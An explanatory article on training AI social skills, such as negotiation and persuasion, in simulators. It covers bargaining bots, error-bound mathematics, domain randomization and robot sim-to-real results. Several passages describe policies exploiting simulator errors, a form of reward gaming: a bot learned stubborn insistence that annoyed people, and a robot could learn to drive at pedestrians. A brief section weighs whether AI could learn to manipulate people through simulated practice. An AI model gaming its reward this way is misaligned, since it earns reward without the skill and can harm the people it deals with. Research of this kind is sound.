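# Can social and institutional skills be learned in simulation?

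## What it means to train a social skill in a simulator

Training in simulation is a machine learning method in which a program practises a task in an artificial version of the setting where it will later work. Engineers have taught robots to walk and drones to race this way, because a crash in a simulator damages no equipment and modern hardware can run thousands of simulated robots at once. Researchers also apply the method to dealings between people. The program practises on simulated buyers, sellers or customers before it meets real ones, and what it learned may or may not work with them. An early experiment with haggling shows how the method works and how it can fail.

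*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a bot built to bargain over second-hand goods by text message. The researchers paid people to haggle in pairs over listings from the classified-advertising site Craigslist, which gave 6,682 conversations. In one, a seller asks $275 for a ten-year-old television, the buyer offers $150, and they settle on $225 with delivery. The researchers trained a neural network on these conversations to imitate human bargainers. Given the exchange so far, the network picks the next move, such as "propose $150", and a second component looks up a fitting sentence. The bot began as one of these imitators and practised by bargaining 5,000 times with another that was frozen, meaning it no longer learned. The researchers then put the bot online to bargain with hired people.

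The frozen partner is a *simulator*, a program that stands in for the real environment and responds to each action with a next state or reply. The bot chooses each action using a rule called its *policy*, which here is a neural network. At the end of each bargain, the bot received a *reward*, a number scoring the outcome. A seller got 1 for the full listing price, 0 for a price halfway between the listing price and the buyer's private target, and −1 if the talks ended without a deal. The buyer of the television had a target of $192, so the halfway point was $233.50, and the sale at $225 was worth about −0.2 to the seller and 0.2 to the buyer. *Reinforcement learning* uses these rewards to train the policy by trial and error. The program isn't told which moves were good, so after each bargain it compares the reward with the average so far and adjusts the network to make all the moves in that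 bargain more likely if the reward was above average and less likely if it was below.

The bot learned to state its demands and not compromise. The simulated partner often agreed after a few turns, but real people got annoyed. The bot got everything it wanted in the deals it closed, but it closed a deal in only 22% of its chats, compared with 91% for pairs of people. The 5,000 rounds of practice lowered the bot's average reward with people. If a failed chat counts as −1, as it did in training, the bot averaged about −0.56, while the imitator without that practice averaged about −0.11.

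The bots of 2018 learned bargaining language from a few thousand chats. Today's bots use *large language models* (LLMs), networks that first learn to predict the next word in enormous bodies of text, a stage called *pretraining*. *Post-training* is the training that follows, which pushes the model towards wanted behaviour, and reinforcement learning is one of its main methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, which makes the supply of practice material more important than before.

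Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, post-trained a mid-sized language model as a buyer. Its simulated seller was the same model in its original state, with instructions to sell as dearly as possible and never below cost. In each of about 60 rounds of training the buyer played out 512 bargains over products from Amazon, some 30,000 in all. When the two sides struck a deal, the reward was

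R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price. As long as the budget exceeds the cost, R is the share of the bargaining room that the buyer captures. Over a bottle of cologne with a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24, the untrained model opened at $50 and soon jumped to its limit of $56, which earns nothing. The trained one opened at $10, moved to $25 and then to $30, declared that it could go no higher, and got the cologne for $30, a reward of 0.79.

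This simulated seller walked away from absurd offers, and the buyer learned from that. Between the twelfth and twentieth rounds, the buyer's opening offers were so low that many negotiations failed. Then it began to concede, and the deal rate recovered to about 90%. On products outside the training set, its average reward was 0.77, up from 0.01 before training. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a seller it had not encountered before, its reward was 0.41, more than twice what GPT-5.4 achieved as a buyer. But every seller in the study was a program, so we don't know how a person selling a bottle of cologne would respond to an opening offer of $10.

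### The reality gap and the performance gap

Roboticists have precise names for what went wrong in 2018. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the *reality gap* as the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. One part of it concerns what a robot's sensors perceive, which matters little in a text chat. The other part concerns dynamics. Take a situation s and an action a. The simulator produces one spread of possible next situations and the world produces another. A measure of dissimilarity D compares the two spreads, and the gap is the average of D over the situations and actions that occur in the real world:

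G_dyn = average of D( T_sim(next | s, a), T_real(next | s, a) )

In a negotiation s is the conversation so far, a is the bot's next message, and T describes how the other side replies. The *performance gap*, by contrast, belongs to a particular policy. If J(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns, then

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) measured both terms of that subtraction. Its bots divided books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side privately valued the whole pile at 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The simulator was again a fixed model trained to imitate human negotiators. The paper compared four bots: one that only imitated humans, one that was also trained by reinforcement learning in 4,086 simulated conversations, an imitator that planned ahead by playing out possible continuations before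 each message, and one that combined reinforcement learning with planning.

| Policy | Points with simulated partner | Points with people | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Planning ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

The simulated partner is the same in every row, yet the performance gap ranges from 0.7 to 3.7 points. The planner's gap is three times the plain imitator's, but the planner still scored highest of the four with people. So a large gap does not prove that the simulator was useless, and a policy that does equally badly with the simulated partner and with people has no gap. Finding out whether practice helped requires comparing scores with real people before and after the practice.

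Aljalbout and colleagues add that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. A policy can *transfer*, or carry over to the real setting, as long as it is robust to the differences. In haggling, a simulated seller may write stilted English, know nothing about televisions and agree a turn too early. A buyer who practises on it can still learn to open low and concede slowly, provided that those moves also beat the alternatives with people. The buyer's options need to rank in roughly the same order in the simulator as in the real world, but much else in the simulator can be wrong. Engineers also seek robustness through domain randomization, which means training across many versions of a simulator with varied settings so that the real world resembles one of them.

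*Simulator exploitation* occurs when a policy learns to earn reward from the simulator's mistakes instead of learning the skill. Aljalbout and colleagues include wrong assumptions about human behaviour among the mistakes a policy can exploit. Liu and colleagues guarded against one such mistake with a check that intercepted any seller's reply offering a price below cost, so the buyer could not earn reward from concessions the seller's own rules forbade. The 2018 bot was trained without a similar check on the value of insistence. Reinforcement learning tends to find these weak spots because it favours whatever earns reward, and rewards inside the simulator don't show whether the policy has learned a skill or exploited an error.

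### Three standards for a simulated person

Researchers who build simulated people disagree on how to judge them, and a simulator that meets one standard may fail another. *Distributional fidelity* is how closely the spread of simulated answers or actions matches that of a real population. Lewis and colleagues' practice partner seems to do fairly well by this standard. When it negotiated with a copy of itself, 76% of its messages also appeared in the human conversations it had learned from, and it reached agreement 88% of the time, compared with 80% for pairs of people.

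*Interactive fidelity* is how closely a simulated person's responses to the other side's behavior match a real person's, turn by turn. The same partner did badly on this measure. It was far more likely than real people to give in to an opponent who kept rephrasing one demand, whereas people often preferred to leave with nothing. Averages over ordinary conversations can hide this fault, presumably because people seldom make the same demand five times in a row, but the reward pushed the bot toward this rare behavior.

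Better language models have not fixed the fault. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play a customer dealing with an automated service agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. The researchers call this an "easy mode" for the agent.

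*Training utility* is how well a policy trained in the simulator does with real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) propose measuring simulators this way. They train several assistants that differ only in the simulated user they practised on, then let people choose between the assistants' answers. Their comparison includes *role-playing simulators*, which are language models instructed to act as a person without further training on human data, and *fine-tuned simulators*, which are language models given further training on records of what real people wrote. Training utility is the standard that matters for teaching a skill, but it is also the most expensive to apply because it requires the real people whom the simulator was supposed to replace.

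By that standard, the simulated partner in *Deal or No Deal?* failed, because reinforcement learning against it lowered the model's score with people from 4.7 to 4.3. A simulated partner could also teach a skill without resembling a person. For example, a week of practice against a few lines of code that end the talks whenever a buyer repeats an offer might have broken the haggling bot's worst habit, which was repeating offers.

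### Persuasion, negotiation and work inside organizations

Negotiation with known stakes is the easiest social skill to study because it usually involves two parties, it ends within minutes (the buyer in the Amazon experiment could send at most six messages), and the agreed price directly determines the reward.

Persuading one person also takes one other party and often a single conversation, but it is harder to tell whether it worked. Someone may say yes to end the discussion, or change their mind back the next morning. It also matters how much the person gives up by agreeing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) points to a set of tests of AI persuasion in which some participants reported whether they believed a claim and others gave up a £20 bonus to charity. Neither result shows much about whether a system could talk people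 into something that harms them.

Getting things done in an organization can take months. Winning a budget or changing how a hospital admits patients involves dozens of people with partly hidden aims, who talk to one another and remember past dealings. Feedback is late and ambiguous. If the board approves a project in the ninth month, nobody can say with much confidence which of several hundred emails and meetings brought it about, and a learning program would have to work that out from a single approval. Repetition is also slow. Five thousand six-month projects would take 2,500 years one after another, and two and a half years even in a company that could run them in a thousand departments at once.

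Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI progress is slow wherever a task is hard to simulate and mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. They add that much of what an organization knows is tacit, and that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. Practice on real people is also visible, since a system that learned manipulation by trying it on thousands of strangers would leave thousands of witnesses.

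Others expect simulation to supply the missing practice. Suh and colleagues give the usual reasons for simulating users, which are that it is cheap, it scales, and it spares people from contact with half-trained models. If simulated colleagues were good enough, a system could get the equivalent of decades of practice in office politics before it worked with a real manager, and the slowness of real practice would no longer protect anyone. Sceptics reply that building such colleagues would require already having the skill.

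## What the mathematics says about learning from an imperfect simulator

A simulator's errors matter more in a long conversation than in a short one, because each reply affects everything that comes after it. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the basic result on how such errors add up, the *simulation lemma*, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. The lemma puts an upper limit on how much a policy's performance in the simulator can differ from its performance in reality.

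### How errors add up over a conversation

Suppose a conversation lasts H turns. At each turn the program sends a message and the other side replies, and at the end the program gets a reward between 0 and 1. *Total variation* measures how wrong the simulator is about a single reply. It is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any reply or group of replies. If real sellers accept a certain offer 30% of the time, make a counter-offer 50% of the time and walk away 20% of the time, while simulated sellers accept 32%, counter 50% and walk away 18%, the total variation is 0.02. Let e be the largest total variation at any point in the conversation.

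In the example, 98 of every 100 simulated replies can be paired with an identical real reply. In general, a total variation of e allows a pairing in which the two replies differ in only a share e of cases. Now let the same policy talk to the simulated seller and the real one. As long as the replies match, the two conversations are identical and the policy sends the same messages in both. The chance that they part at any given turn is at most e, so the chance that they part at some point in H turns is at most H times e. If they never part, the rewards are equal. If they do, the rewards differ by at most 1. On average, then,

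| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ He

The left-hand side is the performance gap. But training also involves a choice between policies, and the simulator may favour the wrong one. Let A be the policy that would do best with people and B the policy that does best in the simulator. The simulator may underrate A by up to He and overrate B by up to He. Since B scores at least as well as A in the simulator,

J_real(B) ≥ J_sim(B) − He ≥ J_sim(A) − He ≥ J_real(A) − 2He

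So the policy that looks best in the simulator loses at most 2He compared with the best policy for real people.

With 10 turns and an error of 0.02 per reply, the simulator's estimate of any policy's reward is off by at most 0.2, and the trained policy loses at most 0.4. If the best possible policy would earn 0.8 with people, the trained one earns at least 0.4. With 50 turns, the limit on the error in the estimate rises to 1, which is uninformative because the reward always lies between 0 and 1. A slightly more careful calculation uses the chance that all 50 replies match, which is at least 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 0.36. This lowers the limit for a single policy to 0.64, but the limit on the trained policy's loss is twice that, which is still more than 1. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 over 50 turns would require a simulator that differs from people in at most one reply per thousand.

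These are worst cases, in which every mismatched reply turns a complete success into a complete failure. Most mismatches do much less damage. Total variation is also a strict measure for text, since it counts a simulated seller as wrong for writing "no thanks" where a real one writes "no, thank you". Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, proves a version of the lemma that counts only the difference a reply makes to the reward the policy can expect afterwards. On that measure, stilted English adds no error if it doesn't affect the deal. But measuring the error then requires knowing how each reply affects the final outcome, which is often unknown with real people.

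Kearns and Singh's original lemma was stricter. It required the probability of every possible next state to be accurate within a margin that shrinks with the square of the number of states. That is feasible for a small maze but not for conversations, because there are astronomically many possible ones.

### Why training finds the errors

The pairing argument uses only the turns that the two conversations reach. The simulator can therefore be badly wrong in situations the policy never reaches, because only the sum of its errors along the policy's own path matters.

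A simulated seller might have an error of 0.02 per turn in ordinary haggling and 0.5 when a buyer repeats the same demand for the fifth time. Human buyers rarely do that, so a test on records of human bargaining would find an error of about 0.02. Over a ten-turn conversation, that result would imply a total error of up to 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, but a policy that reaches the fifth repetition once could have a total error of up to 9 × 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.68. A similar effect probably explains why the performance gap in *Deal or No Deal?* widened with reinforcement learning.

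A policy's simulated score is its real score plus the simulator's error, so a search for the highest simulated score favours policies the simulator overrates as well as policies with real skill. If 100 policies would all earn 0.5 with people, and the simulator's errors are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the winner will score about 0.6 in the simulator and still earn 0.5 with people. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, call this kind of overestimate the *simulation optimization bias*. They report that it is always optimistic, and that its expected size falls as the policy trains on more simulated environments, provided that the real environment comes from the same distribution.

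In that example, the search only makes the chosen policy look better than it is. The search does harm when the simulator's largest errors favour bad policies, because a large enough error makes a bad policy score higher than a better one. This is called simulator exploitation, and it can happen without any intent on the program's part. In robotics, Koos and colleagues proposed in 2010, as Muratore and colleagues recount, that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models poorly. Longer training can make this worse, because a longer search reaches rarer errors.

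One defence is to keep the policy where the simulator is reliable. Kearns and Singh's program builds its own model of its surroundings and counts a state as "known" once it has tried every action there often enough. The model merges all other states into one that gives no reward and has no exit, so a policy gains nothing in simulation by leaving the known states. They prove that either some policy that stays among the known states is nearly as good as the best policy overall, or some policy has a fair chance of soon reaching an unknown state, where the program can collect data. In a 2026 lecture course at the University of Washington, Jamieson describes the benefit of such pessimism when the data are fixed in advance. A program that treats its fitted model as correct loses performance to uncertainty about both the best policy and the one it chose, which correspond to the two He terms above,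 whereas a program that lowers its estimates where data are thin loses performance only to uncertainty about the best policy.

But a pessimistic simulator can also miss good options. Suppose a fundraiser has 1,000 possible opening lines, of which 999 succeed half the time and one succeeds 60% of the time. A simulator that gives every line a 50% chance is wrong about only one line, but it gives no help in finding that line. Jiang proves that in cases like this the program needs about as many *live trials* (attempts on real people whose outcomes it can learn from) as it would with no simulator. In this example, it needs on the order of 1,000 / 0.1², or 100,000.

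Optimistic errors are easier to fix. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an action will succeed, the trained policy tries it, fails with real people, and exposes the error. In Jiang's procedure, the program trains a policy in the simulator, tests it in the real environment, and compares the reward with the simulator's prediction. If the reward falls short, the program records what happened and corrects the simulator's faulty entries. If nobody can edit the simulator, the program instead ends a simulated conversation whenever it reaches a faulty entry. Either way, it then trains again.

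The number of live trials depends on how many entries are wrong, not on how many states there are, as long as the simulator stays optimistic even after some of its errors have been repaired. The number can still be enormous: with five wrong entries, ten turns and a tolerated loss of 0.1, Jiang's formula for the version that ends conversations gives about 2.5 million live conversations, ignoring constants and logarithms. The saving also depends on alternating between the simulator and live trials, since no method can achieve it if the program gathers all its live data without consulting the simulator first. Exploitation is therefore most dangerous when training ends before anyone tries the policy on people.

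### Training across many simulators

Domain randomization attacks the problem from another side, by denying the policy a single simulator whose errors it could learn. As an algorithm it is short:

1. Choose which settings of the simulator will vary, and over what range. For a simulated seller these might be the lowest acceptable price, patience and readiness to take offence.
2. At the start of each practice conversation, draw a value for every setting at random and keep it fixed until the end. Do not show the values to the policy.
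3. Let the policy play out the conversation and collect its reward.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its average reward over all the draws, and return to step 2.

Roboticists often put the finished policy to work with no further training. A trick that succeeds only against one kind of seller raises the average very little, so training no longer favors it. Muratore and colleagues recommend that designers start with a few essential settings, because the effort needed to estimate the average grows exponentially with their number. They also describe adversarial versions, in which a second program makes the simulation as difficult as it can. Without limits, that program can create unwinnable situations, from which the policy learns nothing.

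Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, calculated how much a policy trained this way can lose. They assume that the real world is one of the simulated ones (or close to some of them, when there are infinitely many), and that training finds the policy with the highest average reward across the simulated worlds. The loss is how much less that policy earns in the real world than the best policy for the real world would. Each of the H turns gives a reward of at most 1, so the loss can't exceed H.

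| Conditions | How the loss can grow with H |
|---|---|
| Finitely many worlds, mistakes recoverable, worlds distinguishable | log³ H |
| Finitely many worlds, mistakes recoverable | √H |
| Infinitely many worlds, mistakes recoverable, a fair share of them close to the real one | √H |
| Mistakes can be permanent | H |
| Very many worlds, hardly any close to the real one | H |

Where the loss grows slowly, it does so because a good policy can use its early turns to find out which world it is in, then play the best strategy for that world. This requires memory, because a policy that reacts only to the latest reply can't combine clues from earlier ones. Chen and colleagues stress that the guarantee depends on memory as much as on randomization. If the worlds are nearly identical, telling them apart takes longer, and the loss can grow like the square root of H. Leaving out constants, that is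 10 after 100 turns and 100 after 10,000 turns, so the loss per turn falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The simulation lemma offers no such improvement over time. The difference comes from the assumption that one of the simulated worlds is right, which lets the policy work out which one as it goes.

*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) later tightened log³ H to log H. When H is 10,000 turns, log³ H is about 781, log H is about 9, and √H is 100.

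The limit depends on the number of simulated worlds, M, because the policy is chosen for its average performance across them. Suppose that some policy, perhaps "investigate first, then play to win", loses at most C in each world. The policy with the best average can't do worse in total, so its losses across all the worlds add up to at most MC. In the worst case, all of that loss falls in one world, which may be the real one. With the other terms in the proof, the square-root limit becomes proportional to √(M³H). For ten simulated types of customer, this exceeds H in any conversation of fewer than 1,000 turns. Ordinary bargaining ends long before the guarantee becomes meaningful, though the policy may do much better than its guarantee.

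### Do people meet the conditions?

The most important condition is coverage, which means that the real person must be among the simulated ones or very close to one of them. An engineer who doesn't know how slippery a floor is can try every plausible value, but the ways people differ are harder to list. A designer can instruct one language model to play a thousand sellers, some rude and some in a hurry, but they may all share habits that the instructions never mention. If every seller gives in the fifth time a demand is repeated, the policy can exploit all thousand as easily as one. The simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' comparison were too similar to one another, which suggests that this is a real danger.

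Making the range of simulated people as wide as possible also has a drawback. In Chen and colleagues' theorem for infinitely many worlds, the main term of the limit is inversely proportional to the probability that a random draw lands close to the real world. If one simulated customer in a hundred resembles the real one, that term is a hundred times larger than if they all did.

A policy with the best average result can also serve an unusual person badly, even when the simulation included that person. One of Chen and colleagues' constructions translates into a conversation of 50 turns and 205 types of customer. A standard sales pitch earns 0.5 points per turn with every type. Admitting the product's faults frankly earns less than 0.25 with 204 types and 1 with the remaining type. Trying frankness once with each of the 204 loses more than 51 points in total, while the most it could gain with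 the remaining type is 25. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it, and earns 25 points from that customer when it could have earned 50.

Recoverability is doubtful in many social settings. Formally, it requires that the program can get from any state to any other within a limited number of turns on average. Chen and colleagues show what happens without it, using a world in which the first move decides everything. In social terms, there are four types of client, each of whom trusts only one style of first approach and never again deals with anyone who chose another. The program can't tell the types apart beforehand, so it picks the wrong style three times out of four and earns nothing from then on. Its memory doesn't help, because it gets the information only after the mistake.

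If the state is everything said so far, no conversation meets this condition, because nobody can unsay anything. The condition can hold only for a summary of the state, such as the current offer and the other side's goodwill, and only if a program can win back lost goodwill. A buyer who offends the owner of a used television can look for another television, but a new employee caught lying to the finance director may have to work with that director for years. In this respect, haggling with strangers looks better suited to simulated practice than office politics, although the theorems don't establish how often people forgive. If one first approach is acceptable to every type, a policy trained on all of them can at least learn to begin with it.

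The other side must also reveal its type early enough for the knowledge to be useful. Negotiators have good reasons to hide theirs, and a seller desperate for cash will try to sound like one with three other buyers. Hiding does no harm if the two types would respond identically to everything, because then the same policy suits both. It is a problem when two types behave alike for months and then differ when it matters. For example, two suppliers may both deliver on time until there is a shortage, when only one of them still does. The event that distinguishes them may happen only once, and by then it is too late to choose the other supplier. Language models that reread the whole conversation can remember what they need within a single chat, but for dealings that last months they need records kept over the whole period.

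All the theorems also treat each simulated person as a fixed rule for replying, but real people adjust. For example, sellers who learn that a popular bot always concedes on its third message will wait for it. Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique. When policy changes, people change their behaviour, so patterns found in old data may stop holding.

### What records of real behaviour add

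Chen and colleagues' program is trained without any real data. Companies often have some, such as logs of past sales calls, and offline domain randomization uses these records to choose which simulators to train on. As Fickinger and colleagues describe it, the method finds the distribution of simulator settings that makes the recorded replies most probable, then trains the program on simulators drawn from that distribution. They prove that as the records grow without limit, the distribution narrows to the true settings. The proof requires some technical conditions on the simulators and two substantial assumptions: some choice of settings must match the real world, and the records must be informative enough to rule out all other settings.

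The benefit follows from the averaging argument. With 1,000 equally likely simulators, the real-world loss can be up to 1,000C. If the fitted spread puts half its weight on the right simulator, the limit falls to 2C.

If the records aren't informative enough, the fitted settings approach a set of explanations that the data can't separate. For example, records of ordinary haggling fit a seller who gives in when a buyer repeats a demand for the fifth time just as well as one who walks out, because buyers in those records hardly ever repeat a demand that often. More records of the same kind won't show how the seller would react. That requires a live trial in which someone repeats a demand five times to a real seller.

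A population of people also raises a difficulty that a single robot arm doesn't, because the theorem assumes one true setting and the method treats the records as separate exchanges. Suppose the state includes only the offer on the table. The records will show 50% acceptance of a $150 offer if half of all sellers always accept it and the other half always refuse, but also if every seller accepts half the time. Repeating a refused offer is pointless in the first population but works half the time in the second, so a designer who confuses the two could train a bot to pester people. To avoid this, the designer has to keep each person's replies together and include the conversation history in the state.

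Fickinger and colleagues also consider the case where no setting of the simulator matches the real world. They prove that the loss is at most the policy's shortfall inside the fitted simulator plus 2H²Δ, where Δ is the largest total variation between the fitted simulator and reality in any situation. H is squared because rewards arrive at every turn, and one wrong reply can spoil all the later rewards. As a share of the H points available, the added loss is 2HΔ, the same as in the simulation lemma. More records can bring the simulator only as close to people as its family of settings allows, and any remaining error can again add up with every turn.

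## What robots trained in simulation did in the real world

Roboticists have been moving policies from simulators to real machines since the 1990s, and their early work shows both the problem of policies exploiting simulator errors and a remedy for it. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Three years later, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this warning in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, using the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across.

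The researchers measured the robot's sensors and motors, built a simulator from the measurements, and used it to train neural networks by artificial evolution. This method keeps the best-scoring networks and mixes and alters them to make new ones. The two tasks were to drive around an arena without hitting anything and to find a lamp. The researchers tried each task with no random noise in the simulator, with as much noise as they had measured on the robot, and with twice as much. They then ran the networks on the real robot and gave marks out of ten for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. With realistic noise, the average marks were 8 for avoiding obstacles and 7.8 for finding the lamp, compared with between 5.4 and 6.8 for the other settings. The marks are subjective and come from five runs per setting, but the individual failures are easy to understand.

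One network evolved without noise circled the simulated arena forever by always turning exactly ninety degrees. It was blind on one side, which didn't matter as long as every turn was exact. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it hit things. Another network, evolved with doubled noise, depended on the extra noise to move forward. When it faced the lamp squarely, its two light sensors fell just short of the level that would drive the robot forward, and in simulation the extra noise kept pushing them over it. The real robot had only ordinary noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

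A policy can therefore exploit noise that is always present. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposed changing the simulator between trials instead, an early form of domain randomization. The designer roughly models the few interactions the task needs, varies them slightly, and randomizes everything else.

Jakobi's simulator for a maze task had about 300 lines of code. The robot had to drive down a corridor, notice which side a light shone from, and turn to that side at a T-junction. To simulate the turn, the program moved the robot from one endless corridor to another and left it facing the wall, so it never had to model the junction itself. Where the real maze has an opening behind the robot, the simulated sensors gave readings that varied arbitrarily between trials. Four hours of computing replaced about 17 months of practice on a robot,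 and the real robot, a Khepera, then turned the right way in all 60 trials, in corridors of three widths.

### A robot hand and its failures

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) later applied the same idea to camera images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*. They trained a network to locate simple objects on a table using only crude computer-generated images with random colours, patterns, lights and camera positions. The network was accurate to about 1.5 cm on real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones. Unrealistic images were enough because they varied so much that the network couldn't depend on their appearance.

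*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes a much harder test at OpenAI. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and a five-fingered robot hand had to carry them out. Training began in a single simulated world with settings based on measurements of the robot, and a program then widened the random variation automatically. From time to time, the program fixed one setting, such as friction, at the edge of its current range and drew the others at random. If the policy's average score over several such trials was high enough, the program moved the edge outward, and if the score was too low, it moved the edge back. By the end, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), and the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

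The researchers compared this method with ranges they had set manually, using a simpler task in which the robot hand turned a block to as many as 50 required positions in a row. Each policy had ten trials on the robot.

| How the ranges were set | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
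| Automatically, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated test used the hand-set ranges, which favoured the first policy, and its high score there did not predict its failure on the robot. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend checking a simulator by the correlation between policies' simulated and real scores. Across the seven policies that OpenAI tested on this version of the robot, the published averages give a fairly high correlation of about 0.69, but the policy with hand-set ranges came third in simulation and sixth on the robot. Small changes to the machine also mattered. A policy from an earlier project had averaged 18.8 successes, but it scored only 4 after the team modified the hand and the simulator.

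Memory helped the policy adapt, as one would expect from the theorems on domain randomization. In simulated trials, as the hand gained experience with a particular cube, its flips became about 1.6 seconds faster. They slowed down again when the researchers erased the policy's memory.

The best policy for the Rubik's Cube practiced for the equivalent of roughly 13,000 years in simulation. Solving a full scramble required 43 successful moves in a row, counting both face turns and flips of the whole cube. With sensors inside the cube reporting the angles of its faces, the hand got at least halfway in six of ten trials and finished in two. With cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished. If all moves are equally risky, a 20% chance of completing 43 moves corresponds to about 96% reliability per move, so even rare mistakes were enough to make most attempts fail.

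### Correcting simulators with real measurements

Wide variation can make a policy needlessly cautious, so engineers also try to make the simulator more accurate. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, did this for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Its stiff limbs and good bearings behave much as textbook mechanics predicts, but its motors don't, because springs, control software and delays come between a command and the resulting force. The researchers recorded commands and forces on the real robot, trained a neural network to predict the force from the command, and put the network in an otherwise conventional simulator.

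The simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and training sessions took at most eleven hours on a personal computer. The engineers then put the walking policy directly on the robot. In a test at four commanded speeds, the robot's average speed was off by 2.2%, about twice the error in simulation. Another policy beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25%, and a third got the robot back on its feet after a fall. The learned part of this simulator was small, and the engineers could collect its training data from the motors it modeled.

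*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone whose training also combined simulation with real data. Its designers used recorded flights to correct the simulator. A common way to correct a simulator is to fit a *residual model*, which predicts the difference between what the simulator calculates and what the machine does, and add that prediction to the simulator's output. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained a network to correct the forces calculated for fast drone flight.

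Swift raced against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track, according to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*. Digital Trends' *AI drone beats pro drone racers at their own game* reports that Swift won 15 of 25 races. Its best lap was half a second faster than the best human lap, according to a summary by the Japanese research agency NEDO. The summary adds that Swift couldn't cope with conditions unlike its training, such as overly bright light in the hangar, and that the human pilots adapted better. A fast lap depends mostly on the aircraft and the gates, so Swift could beat the human pilots without practising on a realistic simulation of them.

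### What is routine and what remains difficult

Walking is now the clearest case in which a policy can go from simulator to robot without any trial and error on the robot itself. An October 2025 survey by Aljalbout and colleagues describes policies that let four-legged robots, and more recently two-legged ones, walk robustly over difficult ground. One method for humanoid robots first trains a "teacher" policy with information that exists only in the simulator, then trains a "student" policy to behave similarly using only what the real robot can sense. Engineers still usually need to test the policy on the real robot. In the survey's general recipe, they then adjust the simulator and train again.

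Robots trained in simulation are less dependable at handling objects. The survey lists successes with dexterous hands and with assembly, but contact remains hard to simulate. Real surfaces deform, and they can stick and then suddenly slip, while simulators often reduce a contact to a few points with a simple rule for friction. A policy trained that way may grip an object too loosely and drop it. Simulators also usually treat objects as rigid, which doesn't work for soft materials. For one soft robot arm driven by air pressure, researchers had to train a network to correct the forces that their physical model got wrong. A simulator can also become less accurate over time as the robot's parts wear out, its motors heat up and its batteries weaken.

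These problems also limit what more computing can achieve. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that robot learning has not yet shown a reliable scaling law, meaning a predictable improvement as training grows, as language models have. The paper attributes this largely to the cost of real data and the limitations of simulation.

Robot simulators also simplify people, usually to figures that follow preset paths and react in basic ways. Aljalbout and colleagues therefore warn that "a policy could take advantage of wrong assumptions in the simulated human behavior". For example, if simulated pedestrians always step aside, a delivery robot can learn to drive straight at people because that is the quickest way through.

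*World models* are simulators learned from recordings rather than written by hand. Given the current situation and an action, these networks predict what will happen next. Some predict video frames, so a policy could in principle practise in generated video. Because the training data are real, the reality gap may be smaller than with hand-written physics, and the survey cites a world-model method that its developers demonstrated on camera-guided drone racing. But prediction errors build up over time, the models do poorly in unfamiliar environments, and generated video can show physically impossible events. The survey treats world models as a promising line of research, but most of the successes it describes still relied on hand-written physics.

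### Which of these advantages carry over to people?

ANYmal's engineers started with known equations, but no comparable equations predict how a seller will respond to a third low offer. Some parts of a deal do follow fixed rules, such as the closing time of an auction or the signatures a purchase requires. A designer could model those exactly and randomize the rest, as Jakobi did. But Jakobi's method works only if the accurately modelled part is enough to perform the task, as walls and wheels were for the maze. Most of bargaining depends on the seller's reactions, and if those vary without any pattern in the simulation, the learner can't learn how to respond to them.

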